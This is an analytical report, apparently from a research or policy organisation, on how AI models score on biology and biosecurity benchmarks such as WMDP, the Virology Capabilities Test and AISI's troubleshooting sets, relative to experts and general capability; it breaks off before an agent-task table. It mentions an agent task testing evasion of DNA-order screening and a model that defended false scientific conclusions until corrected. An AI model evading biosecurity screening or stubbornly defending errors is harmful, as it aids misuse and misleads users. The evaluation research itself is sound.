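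Specialists wrote GPQA's 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry so that a web search would not be enough to answer them. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), specialists scored 65%, or 74% after discounting questions they later recognised as flawed. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, although they had web access and spent over 30 minutes on average. Most testers now use GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions.

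The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a multiple-choice test of knowledge close to what an attacker would need. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 questions, 1,520 of them about biology. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the developers removed everything they considered sensitive.

*PubMedQA* tests reading more than recall. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) built it from research articles whose titles are questions, removing the conclusion from each abstract. The model reads the rest of the abstract and answers yes, no or maybe. Nearly all the questions require reasoning about the abstract's numbers. Always answering "yes" would score 55.2%.

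LAB-Bench, from 2024, is closer to laboratory work. Its multiple-choice tasks cover scientific literature, figures, databases, protocols and molecular biology. One set, CloningScenarios, covers planning how to copy and combine pieces of DNA.

The table compares specialists with models on three of these tests and on AISI's private biology questions. The specialists' score on GPQA Diamond and the later model scores come from *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025). The WMDP baseline comes from *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), and the later PubMedQA score comes from *BioMedLM* (2024).

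| Test | Specialists | Early model score | Later model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 81.3% | 39% (GPT-4) | 76–78% (three models, early 2025) |
| WMDP, biology | 60.5% | 65.5% (Zephyr-7B) | 76.3% (Yi-34B) |
| PubMedQA | 78.0% | 68.1% (2019) | 79.0% (Flan-PaLM) |
| AISI, biology | 38% | about 23% (2022) | about 61% (2025) |

Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, outscored specialists on WMDP's biology questions, so models had passed the specialists before the benchmark existed. On GPQA, the date when models passed specialists depends on the baseline used. The best models of early 2025 scored above the specialists' 74% on the full set but below their 81.3% on GPQA Diamond.

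### Justen's comparison and AISI's question sets

*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) is the broadest comparison of models on these tests. Justen tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight benchmarks covering molecular biology, genetics, cloning, virology and biosecurity, running each benchmark ten times per model. Several models matched or exceeded specialists on the biology questions in GPQA and WMDP and on CloningScenarios. The largest gain was on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of laboratory troubleshooting, where the top score more than quadrupled.

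Scores on PubMedQA and the biology parts of MMLU and WMDP levelled off well below 100%. Justen suspects saturation and errors in the questions. Models still outscored specialists on WMDP, because the specialists scored only 60.5%. Running each benchmark ten times averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but it does not correct a wrong answer key or make a small set of questions more representative.

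AISI's two private question sets leave more room for scores to rise. They cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge, and models must write their answers instead of choosing from a list. Models outscored the biology specialists at the beginning of 2024 and the chemistry specialists later, but AISI says performance in chemistry is quickly catching up.

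Models passed the specialist baseline later in chemistry than in biology partly because the chemists scored higher, at 48% compared with 38% for the biologists. A model that scores 61% on both tests does 60% better than the biologists but only 27% better than the chemists. It would need to score 77% to do 60% better than the chemists. The order in which models passed the two baselines therefore does not show that they learned biology faster than chemistry.

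### Speed compared with general capability

AI models' knowledge of biology seems to have roughly kept pace with their general capability until 2024. It may have lagged when reasoning models appeared, but there is little evidence for this.

Li and colleagues report results for two open-weight models on tests that share the same format. Yi-34B scored 10.8 points higher than Zephyr-7B on WMDP's biology questions (76.3% compared with 65.5%) and 14.4 points higher on MMLU (72.9% compared with 58.5%). After correcting for guessing, the difference in log-odds was 0.61 on the biology questions and 0.78 on MMLU, but only 0.20 on WMDP's security questions. The model with the higher MMLU score also scored considerably higher on hazardous biology, which fits the 2024 study of safetywashing described earlier, in which scores on hazardous knowledge rose closely with general capability. But two models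 are too few to establish how fast biology scores rise with general capability, and the same gain in capability may raise the log-odds by different amounts on the three tests.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* found that early reasoning models scored more than 25% higher on GPQA's physics questions than on its biology and chemistry questions. If that means 25 percentage points, a model with 77% overall would have scored about 91% in physics and 66% in the other two subjects. The paper suggests that step-by-step reasoning helps more in physics because the problems often break down into simple mathematical steps, while biology and chemistry depend more on specific knowledge.

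This is a difference in level, so it shows a lag only if the gap widened when reasoning models arrived. The paper implies that it did, since it attributes the gap to how much physics gained from reasoning. GPQA Diamond also has only 19 biology questions, compared with 93 in chemistry and 86 in physics. With so few questions, a biology score of 66% has a standard error of about 11 points, so the result is mostly about chemistry.

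In Justen's tests, asking models to think step by step did not help much compared with asking for a direct answer, but o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which have built-in extended reasoning, typically did better when they used it. In security, turning on thinking nearly tripled GPT-5's score on CyberGym. Reasoning models are responsible for much of the general index's recent growth, so if reasoning helps less with recall than with other tasks, scores on biology knowledge tests should have fallen somewhat behind the index since 2024.

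AISI's biology questions cover a longer period, over which scores rose from 23% to 61%, a gain of 1.66 in log-odds. At the rates Epoch AI estimates, general capability grew by about 34 ECI points between the end of 2022 and October 2025. Biology kept pace with that growth if log-odds on the test rise by about 0.05 per ECI point. If the slope is 0.08, as it is for WeirdML, biology lagged, advancing by the equivalent of only 21 points. Nobody has published a slope for AISI's test, so its scores can't show whether biology kept pace or lagged.

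Comparing biology's own pace before and after 2024 avoids this problem, because the slope cancels out. General capability rose about 1.9 times as fast from April 2024 as before. On AISI's test, the log-odds rose by 0.73 between 2022 and the beginning of 2024, and by another 0.93 by 2025. The later pace was between 0.8 and 2.5 times the earlier one, depending on when in 2022 and 2025 models reached those scores, so progress in biology may have accelerated as much as general capability did, or not at all.

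### Wrong answer keys and memorised answers

Even these rough comparisons become misleading once scores level off, because biology seems to fall behind as the general index keeps rising. Scores from before the plateau are still usable, but most of those for MMLU and WMDP predate the reasoning models. These tests therefore cannot show whether biology kept up with security after late 2024, the period most of the security evidence covers.

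Mistakes in the test partly determine where scores plateau. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.5% of all questions are flawed. The rate was 2% in college biology and 5% in high-school biology, but 57% in virology. A third of the virology questions had the wrong answer marked as correct, possibly because they were extracted incorrectly from a textbook.

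Of every 100 virology questions, 43 were sound, 20 were unclear or had several right answers, and 37 had a wrong answer marked as correct or no right answer. Someone who knew all the virology would score between 43% and 63%, depending on how many of their answers to the ambiguous questions were marked correct. The ten leading models that Gema and colleagues examined scored between 55% and 60%, close to that maximum. On the sound questions alone, they scored between 86% and 93%, and Llama 3.1 405B moved from 16th place to a tie for first.

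These errors make models appear to lag in biology. The same calculation gives a maximum score between 82% and 88% for MMLU's high-school biology, college biology and virology questions combined, and between 94% and 98% for MMLU as a whole. A model with perfect knowledge of every subject would therefore score at least 10 points lower on biology than on MMLU as a whole. Leaving out virology, or using only the sound questions, removes most of this difference.

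PubMedQA has a ceiling for another reason. Its answer key is based on each abstract's conclusion, which the model does not see, and the rest of the abstract may not settle the question. A person working under the same conditions scored 78.0%. *BioMedLM* reports scores of 75.2% for GPT-4, 79.0% for Flan-PaLM and 81.0% for BioGPT, a specialised model with 1.5 billion parameters. All three are within about three points of the human score, and the smallest model did best. Near this ceiling, scores are a weak measure of general capability.

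Contamination, meaning that a model has seen the test questions in training, raises scores without any gain in skill. A model that had memorised a faulty answer key could even outscore someone with perfect knowledge. Gema and colleagues found possible signs of contamination in law and formal logic, where some models did at least as well on the flawed questions as on the sound ones. They do not report the same pattern for virology.

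Results from a mathematics competition show how large the effect might be. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* reports that Llama 3.1 405B solved 40% of the problems from 1983 to 2024 but only 1% of those from 2025. The new problems may have been harder, but the scores of models with extended reasoning fell far less. MMLU, WMDP and PubMedQA are public, and the conclusions missing from PubMedQA's questions are in the original abstracts online. AISI's private questions are much less exposed to this problem.

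GPQA Diamond has only 19 biology questions, so one lucky answer near the maximum score also distorts the comparison. With a slope of 0.1, going from 17 right answers to 18 would count as a gain of about 7.5 ECI points, or half a year of general progress.

Newer tests could extend the comparison. Humanity's Last Exam includes hundreds of biology and medicine questions at the limit of what specialists know. Models had nearly reached the maximum score or outscored people on parts of LAB-Bench. *LABBench2* (2026) replaces it with more than 1,900 harder and more realistic tasks.

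### Is recall a useful proxy for misuse?

The main objection to measuring danger with recall tests is that their answers are already public. Hendrycks and colleagues took MMLU's questions from free websites, and Li and colleagues restricted WMDP to material that was safe to publish. A model that repeats such material may save its user some searching, but the user could have found it without AI.

Recall tests also leave out most of what a person would need from an assistant. Someone whose experiment has failed has no list of four possible answers, and working out what to ask may be one of the hardest parts. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) criticises most earlier biology benchmarks for relying on a single question and answer, whereas real users can ask follow-up questions over hours or days. Li and colleagues themselves caution that a model with a high WMDP score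 may be unable to combine its knowledge into the necessary sequence of steps.

High scores have also become too common to identify the riskiest models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* uses the specialists' 60.5% on WMDP as one component of a warning threshold for biological risk, and most of the models it tested exceeded that threshold. If even a seven-billion-parameter model from 2023 scores above the specialists, a score above theirs does little to distinguish the new models that need stronger safeguards.

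Defenders of recall tests reply that a model needs broad knowledge to give more useful help. A model that does not know how a laboratory method works is unlikely to explain why the method failed. Low scores are therefore more informative than high ones. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but they do not claim that a high score makes a model dangerous.

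GPQA results also weaken the objection that public knowledge adds nothing. Skilled people from other fields answered only 34% of the questions correctly with web access, 9 points above chance. The best models of early 2025 correctly answered more than three quarters of the harder Diamond questions. Public knowledge can still be out of reach for someone who doesn't know what to search for or how to interpret the results. But GPQA's questions are about ordinary science and require reasoning as well as facts, so these results don't show how much a model would help with a dangerous project.

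Li and colleagues tested whether WMDP scores predict knowledge of more sensitive material. They compared models' scores on the public biology questions with their scores on 122 questions withheld as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B scored about the same on both sets. The researchers then altered the models to remove hazardous knowledge, a procedure called unlearning, and scores fell to a similar level on both sets. WMDP therefore seems to be a fair proxy for recall of more sensitive material. The experiment does not test whether a model could help someone apply that knowledge, because the withheld questions also tested recall.

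These tests now provide little information about frontier models, because none would score low unless its developer had deliberately removed the knowledge. The tests are still useful for checking such a removal. Unlearning reduced Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP's biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its overall MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. However, its scores on MMLU's virology questions dropped sharply, so the procedure also removed harmless knowledge. Developers can thus make a model's biology knowledge lag far behind its general capability, even if the two rise together when nobody intervenes.

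## Laboratory troubleshooting tests and expert scores

Laboratory experiments often fail for reasons that textbooks don't mention. A troubleshooting test describes such a failure and asks what went wrong or what to do next. These questions are closer than recall questions to the help a person in a laboratory would want. Models now score well above specialists on most of these tests. It is harder to tell whether models have improved as fast on these tests as in general capability, because developers run the tests differently and few models have comparable results.

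### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known troubleshooting test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in April 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), 57 virologists helped develop its 322 questions, many of which came from niche problems in their own experiments. The questions are meant to be hard to answer with a web search, and many include an image. They cover fundamental knowledge, visual knowledge and tacit knowledge (know-how learned by doing and seldom written down). SecureBio chose virology methods that could also be used for harm, but left out openly hazardous material.

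Each question lists several statements, and the model has to select every correct one and no incorrect one. Reflection, the company behind the open-weight model Beam, writes out the scoring rule in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026):

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝ_i = S_i]

N is the number of questions, S_i is the set of correct statements for question i, and Ŝ_i is the set the model selects. The bracket equals 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise, so there is no partial credit. Guessing rarely works, because even four statements can be marked in 16 ways.

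The human baseline comes from virologists who answered only questions in their own sub-fields, excluding any they had written or reviewed. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, note that these experts averaged only 22.1% even with internet access.

The scoring rule turns small differences in knowledge into large differences in score. Suppose every question has six statements. Someone who judges each statement correctly with probability q, independently of the others, gets the whole question right with probability q⁶. A score of 22.1% then corresponds to judging 78% of statements correctly, and a score of 52.0% to judging 90% correctly. Judging about 12 more statements in every hundred correctly therefore more than doubles the score.

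### From o3 to GPT-5.5

SecureBio also reports the share of the experts that a model outscores. In the table, the percentiles up to o3 come from AI Frontiers, and the score for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from *Biological weapons development* on TakeOverBench, a website that tracks dangerous capabilities.

| Model | VCT score | Experts outscored |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | – | 53% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | 67% |
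| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | 75% |
| o1 | – | 89% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | below 52.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | 52.0% | 100% |

SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with OpenAI's filter for biological content switched off, and the model got the highest score SecureBio had measured. Gemini 3.1 Pro had already outscored every expert, so the percentile among experts can't rise any further, although the score could still almost double.

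When models "passed the experts" depends on which experts are meant. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, outscored just over half of them, and the first model to outscore all of them came out in 2026.

SecureBio released a revised edition with 279 questions in July 2026. Reflection ran 13 open-weight models on the 107 questions that need no image, on which experts score 21.1%. GLM-5.2 scored highest at 56.4%, followed by Inkling 1T at 55.5%, with Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro tied at 52%. These results are not directly comparable with GPT-5.5's 52.0%, which includes the image questions and comes from the older edition. With 107 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of up to 5 points, so the order of the leading models is unreliable.

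### Why Grok's scores are hard to compare

The developer of the Grok models, xAI, reports much higher VCT scores than SecureBio has measured for any model. The company now trades as SpaceXAI, and it has published VCT results in five model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its safety tests:

| Model card | VCT score | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (August 2025) | 60% via the API, 71% on the web | text only |
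| Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | 61% | text only |
| Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | 54% | not stated |
| Grok 4.5 | 65.5% | described as multimodal |
| Grok 4.6 (August 2026) | 67.4% | described as multimodal |

None of the cards gives the number of questions or the scoring rule, so readers can't confirm that the method matches SecureBio's. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) calls the VCT a multiple-choice benchmark, whereas SecureBio's format allows several correct answers. AI Frontiers also calls the original questions multiple-choice, so the label alone doesn't prove that xAI changed the format. At least the first two scores come from a different set of questions, which leaves out the images. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) nevertheless compares its text-only scores with the experts' 22.1% on the full test. That mismatch is minor if experts do about equally well on both versions, as the 21.1% in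 Reflection's comparison suggests.

The results are also inconsistent. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists Grok 4 at 55% on the VCT instead of the earlier 60% and does not explain the change. If xAI had added the image questions by then, Grok 4.20 should have benefited, because it scored 66% on a test of reading scientific figures, compared with 29% for Grok 4. But Grok 4.20 scored one point lower than Grok 4 on the VCT.

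Grok's virology scores can't extend SecureBio's series because they may not be comparable. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports 67.4% for Grok, while GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%. That gap is 0.65 in log-odds, about twice the gain from o3 to GPT-5.5. The same card reports 67.0% for both models on a software engineering test and scores about two points apart on CyberGym. Grok may be unusually strong in virology, but a difference in questions or scoring is at least as likely to explain the gap.

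### The VCT compared with general capability

OpenAI released o3 and GPT-5.5 about a year apart. Between them, the VCT score rose 8.2 points and the ECI rose 11.5. Converting the VCT scores to log-odds gives

ln(0.438 / 0.562) = −0.25 for o3

ln(0.520 / 0.480) = 0.08 for GPT-5.5

which is a gain of 0.33, or 0.029 per ECI point. It is tempting to treat 0.029 as the slope of the VCT and conclude that virology kept pace with general capability. But that conclusion is built into the calculation. If α is the true slope and s is the extra progress in virology, measured in ECI points, then

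0.33 = α × (11.5 + s)

This single equation has two unknowns, the slope and s. If the slope is 0.08, as it is for WeirdML, then s is −7.4 and virology would have lagged by about six months of general progress. If the slope is 0.02, then s is +5 and virology would have led. Both slopes are consistent with the scores of these two models.

The gain is also uncertain. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% ± 0.3%, a margin that reflects repeated runs on the same questions. A different set of 322 virology questions could have shifted either score by several points. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the gain of 0.33 would have a standard error of about 0.16. The true error is probably smaller because both models answered the same questions. Even so, differences in how two developers train their models could affect scores more than a year of progress does.

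Faulty questions would matter less. If the revised edition is shorter because 43 of the original questions could not be answered correctly, the highest attainable score on the original test would be 87%, and the gain from o3 to GPT-5.5 would be 0.38 instead of 0.33.

The VCT's slope may be shallow. On a similar SecureBio test about human pathogens, the 13 open-weight models that Reflection tested all scored between 48.3% and 61%, a range of only 0.5 in log-odds, although they differ greatly in size. If the VCT separates models just as weakly, its small rise is compatible with virology ability keeping pace with general capability.

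### Molecular biology and human pathogens

SecureBio modelled two further tests on the VCT, both without images. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers work with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider especially open to misuse, including certain influenza viruses, coronaviruses and poxviruses.

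| Test | Questions | Expert reference | GPT-5.5 | Best open-weight model tested by Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT | 200 | 33% | 56.2% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| HPCT | 100 | 31% | 64.7% | 61% (Beam) |

The expert reference scores are higher than the median score of biologists who answered questions in their own fields. GPT-5.5 did better on the pathogen questions than on the routine ones, although people find the two tests about equally hard. These results don't suggest that models' practical knowledge is weaker where misuse would be most serious.

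The open-weight results also show that rankings on such tests are not very informative. Beam came first on the HPCT, third on the VCT and eighth on the MBCT. The top five models on the HPCT were within one point of each other.

### Finding errors in protocols

In other tests, models must find a mistake in a laboratory protocol, the written instructions for an experiment. ProtocolQA, part of LAB-Bench, uses published protocols to which its developers added errors. In the original multiple-choice format, o3 scored 78% and human experts 79%.

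OpenAI also runs ProtocolQA without the answer options, so the model has to find the error and describe it in its own words. GPT-5.3 Codex, a leading model of early 2026, scored 43.8% on this open-ended version, below the expert baseline of 54%.

SpaceXAI's scores on the open-ended version are much higher. Its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports 87.0%, and the newer Grok 4.6 scored 79.6%. Models improved in the months after GPT-5.3 Codex, but a gain of more than 35 points seems unlikely, given that Grok 4.6 scored lower than its predecessor. SpaceXAI asks the model to name the single most important mistake, and its grader may accept answers that OpenAI's would reject. As with the VCT, the two developers' tests may differ in difficulty despite sharing a name.

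ProtocolQA has another weakness as a measure of misuse. Ho and Berg doubt that its artificial errors resemble those people make in practice, and point out that someone with bad intentions could look up the correct protocol. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench addresses part of this problem by using procedures that scientists wrote from their own laboratory work, so a model cannot find the error by comparing the procedure with a published version it saw in training.

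### AISI's troubleshooting and protocol-writing tests

AISI has a private set of troubleshooting questions that require written answers about common problems in experiments. Experts score 44% on the biology questions and 38% on the chemistry questions. AISI first saw a model outperform the experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model it tested did so. The best systems scored almost 90% higher than experts, or about 83% on the biology questions.

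Models first outperformed experts on the questions with images in mid-2025, about a year later than on the text questions. The image questions imitate what a novice might ask during an experiment, for example about contamination or colonies in a dish. Experts score 42%, 48% and 64% on the three tasks.

AISI also asks models to write complete protocols. An AI judge scores each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means at least one essential component is missing. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024. AISI checked the ratings by having some of the protocols tried in a laboratory, which has been done for few other written tests.

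The text questions allow another rough comparison with general capability. If the best score rose from about 44% in mid-2024 to 83% in late 2025, its log-odds rose by 1.8. The highest ECI rose by about 20 points over roughly the same period, from 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 150 for GPT-5. The log-odds therefore rose by about 0.09 per ECI point, three times the figure for the VCT. Either scores on AISI's questions rise more steeply with ECI, or progress in troubleshooting slowed after 2025.

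By a similar calculation, the best Cybench scores rose by about 0.19 per ECI point between late 2024 and late 2025. Per ECI point, security scores therefore seem to have risen twice as fast as troubleshooting scores on AISI's test and six times as fast as those on the VCT. But the two troubleshooting tests differ threefold from each other, so the choice of tests could easily explain a twofold difference between domains. Cybench's public solutions may also have inflated its later scores. These figures therefore don't establish that troubleshooting has improved more slowly than security.

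### Why the tests disagree about experts

Differences between models can't explain all of the disagreement, because it also appears in the results of a single model. Grok 4.1 did nearly three times as well as experts on one test and no better than experts on two others:

| Test | Task | Experts | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, text only | choose the correct statements about a virology problem | 22% | 61% |
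| ProtocolQA | choose the error in a common protocol | 79% | 79% |
| BioLP-Bench | find and correct a mistake in a protocol | 38% | 37% |

Much of the difference comes from the human scores. VCT questions are about niche problems that even a virologist in the right sub-field may never have encountered. A model's training text covers many more niches than any one person has read about. ProtocolQA uses common procedures that many biologists know, so a model has less room to outperform them.

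The VCT's scoring rule also widens the gap between experts and GPT-5.5. If each statement in the six-statement example counted separately, experts would score 78% and GPT-5.5 would score 90%, so the model's score would no longer be more than double the experts' score.

The answer format probably matters less than it seems. Written answers deprive models of the hints in multiple-choice options, but GPT-5.5 still scored 53.2% on SecureBio's World Class Biology, a written-answer test of rare specialist knowledge on which biologists with PhDs averaged less than 14%. AISI's questions also require written answers, and models do much better than experts on them even though they cover common problems. If familiar material were the only thing keeping people competitive on ProtocolQA, we would expect model and human scores on AISI's questions to be closer.

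AISI uses AI graders for its troubleshooting questions and says that checking their quality remains a major part of its work. If these graders give higher scores to long, thorough answers, they may favour models over busy specialists. The human baseline also depends on how much effort people put in. xAI warns that published human scores probably underestimate experts with direct experience of the problem.

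Some results also vary from one model to the next for no obvious reason. Grok 4 scored 47% on BioLP-Bench in August 2025, well above the experts' 38%, but its successor scored just below the experts in November.

### Troubleshooting compared with recall

Troubleshooting tests are now more useful than recall tests for tracking progress. According to AI Frontiers, o1 scored about 87% on WMDP, a recall test of hazardous knowledge. More than a year and a half later, Grok 4.6 scored 90.0% on its biology questions. On the VCT, a troubleshooting test, the best score reported by SecureBio rose from 43.8% to 52.0% in one year, leaving plenty of room for improvement.

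The VCT also tests a more valuable kind of help, since an experienced virologist with a search engine answers only about a fifth of its questions correctly. A model that answers half of them correctly gives users help they could not easily find themselves. Ho and Berg consider the VCT substantially more informative about risk than LAB-Bench or the recall test, because it targets tacit knowledge relevant to work with animal viruses.

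AI Frontiers argues that widely available models raise the risk of biological attack by orders of magnitude, because top virology programmes have trained a few hundred people, whereas hundreds of millions can use a chatbot. It also criticises AI companies for setting warning thresholds so high that real virologists would score below them, even though they have the skills to cause serious harm.

A virologist who scores 22% on the test can run experiments that a model scoring 52% cannot, so the test must leave out much of what makes the virologist capable. The model may not need those abilities itself, because its user does the physical work and may lack only the knowledge. Whether they can succeed together depends on how much of the missing skill the model can put into words.

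It also depends on whether users can recognise bad advice. GPT-5.5 got 48% of the VCT questions wrong, at least in part. Three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours questioning early versions of it and judged its scientific reasoning strong, but they also found that it sometimes misread papers. When it did, it defended its false conclusions until someone pointed out the error. A specialist may notice such a mistake, but a novice might follow the advice and lose weeks.

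### Manual skill and other limits of written tests

In June 2025, Ho and Berg reviewed eight AI companies' biological risk evaluations for Epoch AI. One question was whether the evaluations address the objections of the strongest sceptics, who doubt that language models could help someone make a biological weapon. Some of these sceptics stress somatic tacit knowledge, the physical skill acquired through practice, which written tests generally do not measure. A model can correctly explain why cells died in a dish while its user still cannot handle the cells properly, and better written questions would not test that skill.

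Ho and Berg think this objection has some force but may be overstated. Experts discussing synthetic virology treat manual skill as important but don't seem to rank it above other obstacles. Some tacit knowledge can also be put into words, such as which detail to check first when a result looks odd. Anyone who expected tacit knowledge in general to hold models back should therefore take high VCT scores seriously.

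A second objection is that making a biological weapon requires a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Written tests barely measure this obstacle either. The reply is that many people already have access to suitable laboratories, and that such facilities may not always be necessary. If so, some of these people may mainly lack knowledge.

The review also found that outsiders can rarely judge the evaluations that companies design themselves. For one study of its Claude Opus 4 model, Anthropic set a threshold of five times the performance of people using only the internet, who scored 25%. That puts the threshold at 125%, and Anthropic did not say whether scores could exceed 100%. Four of the eight companies, including xAI, had published no information about biological risk evaluations. xAI has published results since then, but its VCT figures have changed,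 so readers also need to know the method behind each figure.

Like the developers of WMDP, Ho and Berg find low scores reassuring but high scores ambiguous. They do not think the existing tests are strong evidence that models enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still consider Anthropic largely justified in adding stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because the tests could not rule out that danger. They think settling the dispute over manual skill will at least require trials in which people do the work in a laboratory.

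## Combined biology indices, agent tasks and the effect of refusals

Other developers' reports on biology tests have gaps much like those in xAI's model cards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checks developers' reports against STREAM, a framework for describing such tests. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 criteria for any test, and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19.

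In June 2026, SecureBio opened a public dashboard of results from tests it runs itself. The dashboard covers models from nine companies over more than three years and includes over a dozen metrics. SecureBio runs each test with the same settings for every model. It also combines the results into the Bio Capabilities Index, which uses the same method as the ECI.

### Setting the biology index beside the ECI

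SecureBio's announcement includes no growth rate for the index. SecureBio reports that frontier models have passed human experts and that their biology capabilities continue to rise, but both could be true even if those capabilities were improving more slowly than general AI capability.

A growth rate in index points can't show whether biology is improving faster than general capability, because SecureBio chose the unit. A change in that rate is easier to interpret. Suppose four models score 130, 140, 150 and 160 on the ECI and 50, 60, 70 and 75 on a biology index. The biology score rises by 10 points for each of the first two 10-point gains on the ECI, but by only 5 for the third. Biology's pace relative to general capability has halved, and this would still be true if all the biology scores were multiplied by three.

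The dashboard covers three years, including April 2024, when the ECI began to rise almost twice as fast. If biology kept pace with general capability throughout, the Bio Capabilities Index should have sped up by the same factor around that date. An unchanged slope would mean that biology has fallen behind since then.

Separate tests are only a rough substitute for this comparison. The table adds World Class Biology, SecureBio's 96-question test of rare specialist knowledge, to the two troubleshooting tests discussed earlier. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 56.2% on it. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released seven months after GPT-5.2. The ECI figure for this test is calculated by assuming the general trend of 14 points a year.

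| Test | Comparison | Gain in log-odds | ECI gain | Log-odds per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | o3 to GPT-5.5 | 0.33 | 11.5 | 0.03 |
| World Class Biology | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.50 | about 8 | 0.06 |
| AISI, troubleshooting | best models, mid-2024 to late 2025 | 1.8 | about 20 | 0.09 |

Because the steepness of these tests is unknown, the rates don't show whether biology leads or lags. An index built by the ECI method would treat much of the difference between the rates as a difference in steepness and estimate one capability from all the tests.

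Even a single tester's results can shift between reports. SecureBio measured 53.2% on World Class Biology for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5. It later reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies about 59% for GPT-5.5. The difference of about six points between the two GPT-5.5 scores may come from changes OpenAI made before release or from the test setup. It is about half the gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol.

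### Questions that still separate the models

An index can also hide which questions produce the gains. In the RAND study *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore examined individual tasks to find out what AI can do now that it could not do before. They combined item response theory with a classification of what the tasks mean.

Item response theory fits a logistic curve to each question instead of each benchmark. In the version that *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses, a model of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

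p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty and a its steepness, here called discrimination. The guessing floor c is 1/k for a question with k options and 0 for a written answer. With no guessing, the information that one answer gives about ability is

I(θ) = a² p(1 − p)

As with whole benchmarks, questions are most informative when a model's success rate is in the middle of the range. Testers learn as much from one question that a model gets right half the time as from about 13 that it gets right 98% of the time.

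Ellison and colleagues found that many of the biology tasks are no longer informative, but a "discriminating frontier" of tasks still separates models. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk.

Uninformative questions can make biology seem to lag behind general capability. Suppose every current model answers the same 60 of a test's 100 questions correctly. An older model also solves 10 of the other 40, and a newer one solves 20. Their overall scores are 70% and 80%, a gain of 0.54 in log-odds. On the other 40 questions alone, their scores are 25% and 50%, a gain of 1.10, so including the 60 easy questions cuts the measured gain by about half.

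*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* sets aside every question that the three most capable reference models all answer correctly, because these are too easy to be informative, and estimates ability from the rest. Other questions are uninformative because they are too hard for any model. According to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), a small sample of models makes both problems worse because their answers vary less. For instance, if all ten models in a sample fail a question, the data cannot show whether it is slightly too hard or far too hard for them.

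Recent gains come from difficult tasks, which is partly what one would expect even if models improved equally at everything. Assuming questions with a discrimination of 1 and no guessing, if a model's ability rises by 1, its chance of success on a question 3 units below its original ability rises from 95% to 98%. On a question exactly at its original ability, the chance rises from 50% to 73%, and on one 3 units above, from 5% to 12%. The same improvement in ability therefore produces gains of 3, 23 and 7 percentage points.

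RAND's finding of gains on difficult, risk-relevant tasks still suggests that models have improved at more than textbook biology. To find out whether these skills have grown faster than others, researchers would need to compare the gains with those on harmless tasks of the same difficulty. The tasks' link to real-world risk is also theoretical, because Ellison and colleagues did not observe anyone using a model to cause harm.

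### Agent tasks in biology

In agent tests, a model must complete a task with software tools instead of answering questions about it. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three tasks. In Fragment Design, the agent divides a DNA sequence into pieces that a supplier can make and a laboratory can join. Screening Evasion tests whether the agent could get DNA past the checks suppliers use to detect dangerous orders. In Liquid Handling Robot, the agent writes code for a laboratory robot to join DNA pieces. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes manipulating viral DNA as a crucial step towards engineering a dangerous virus.

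Each model attempted every task ten times and received partial credit for each requirement it met. The scores below exclude refusals, and the share of refusals is in brackets where it exceeds 1%.

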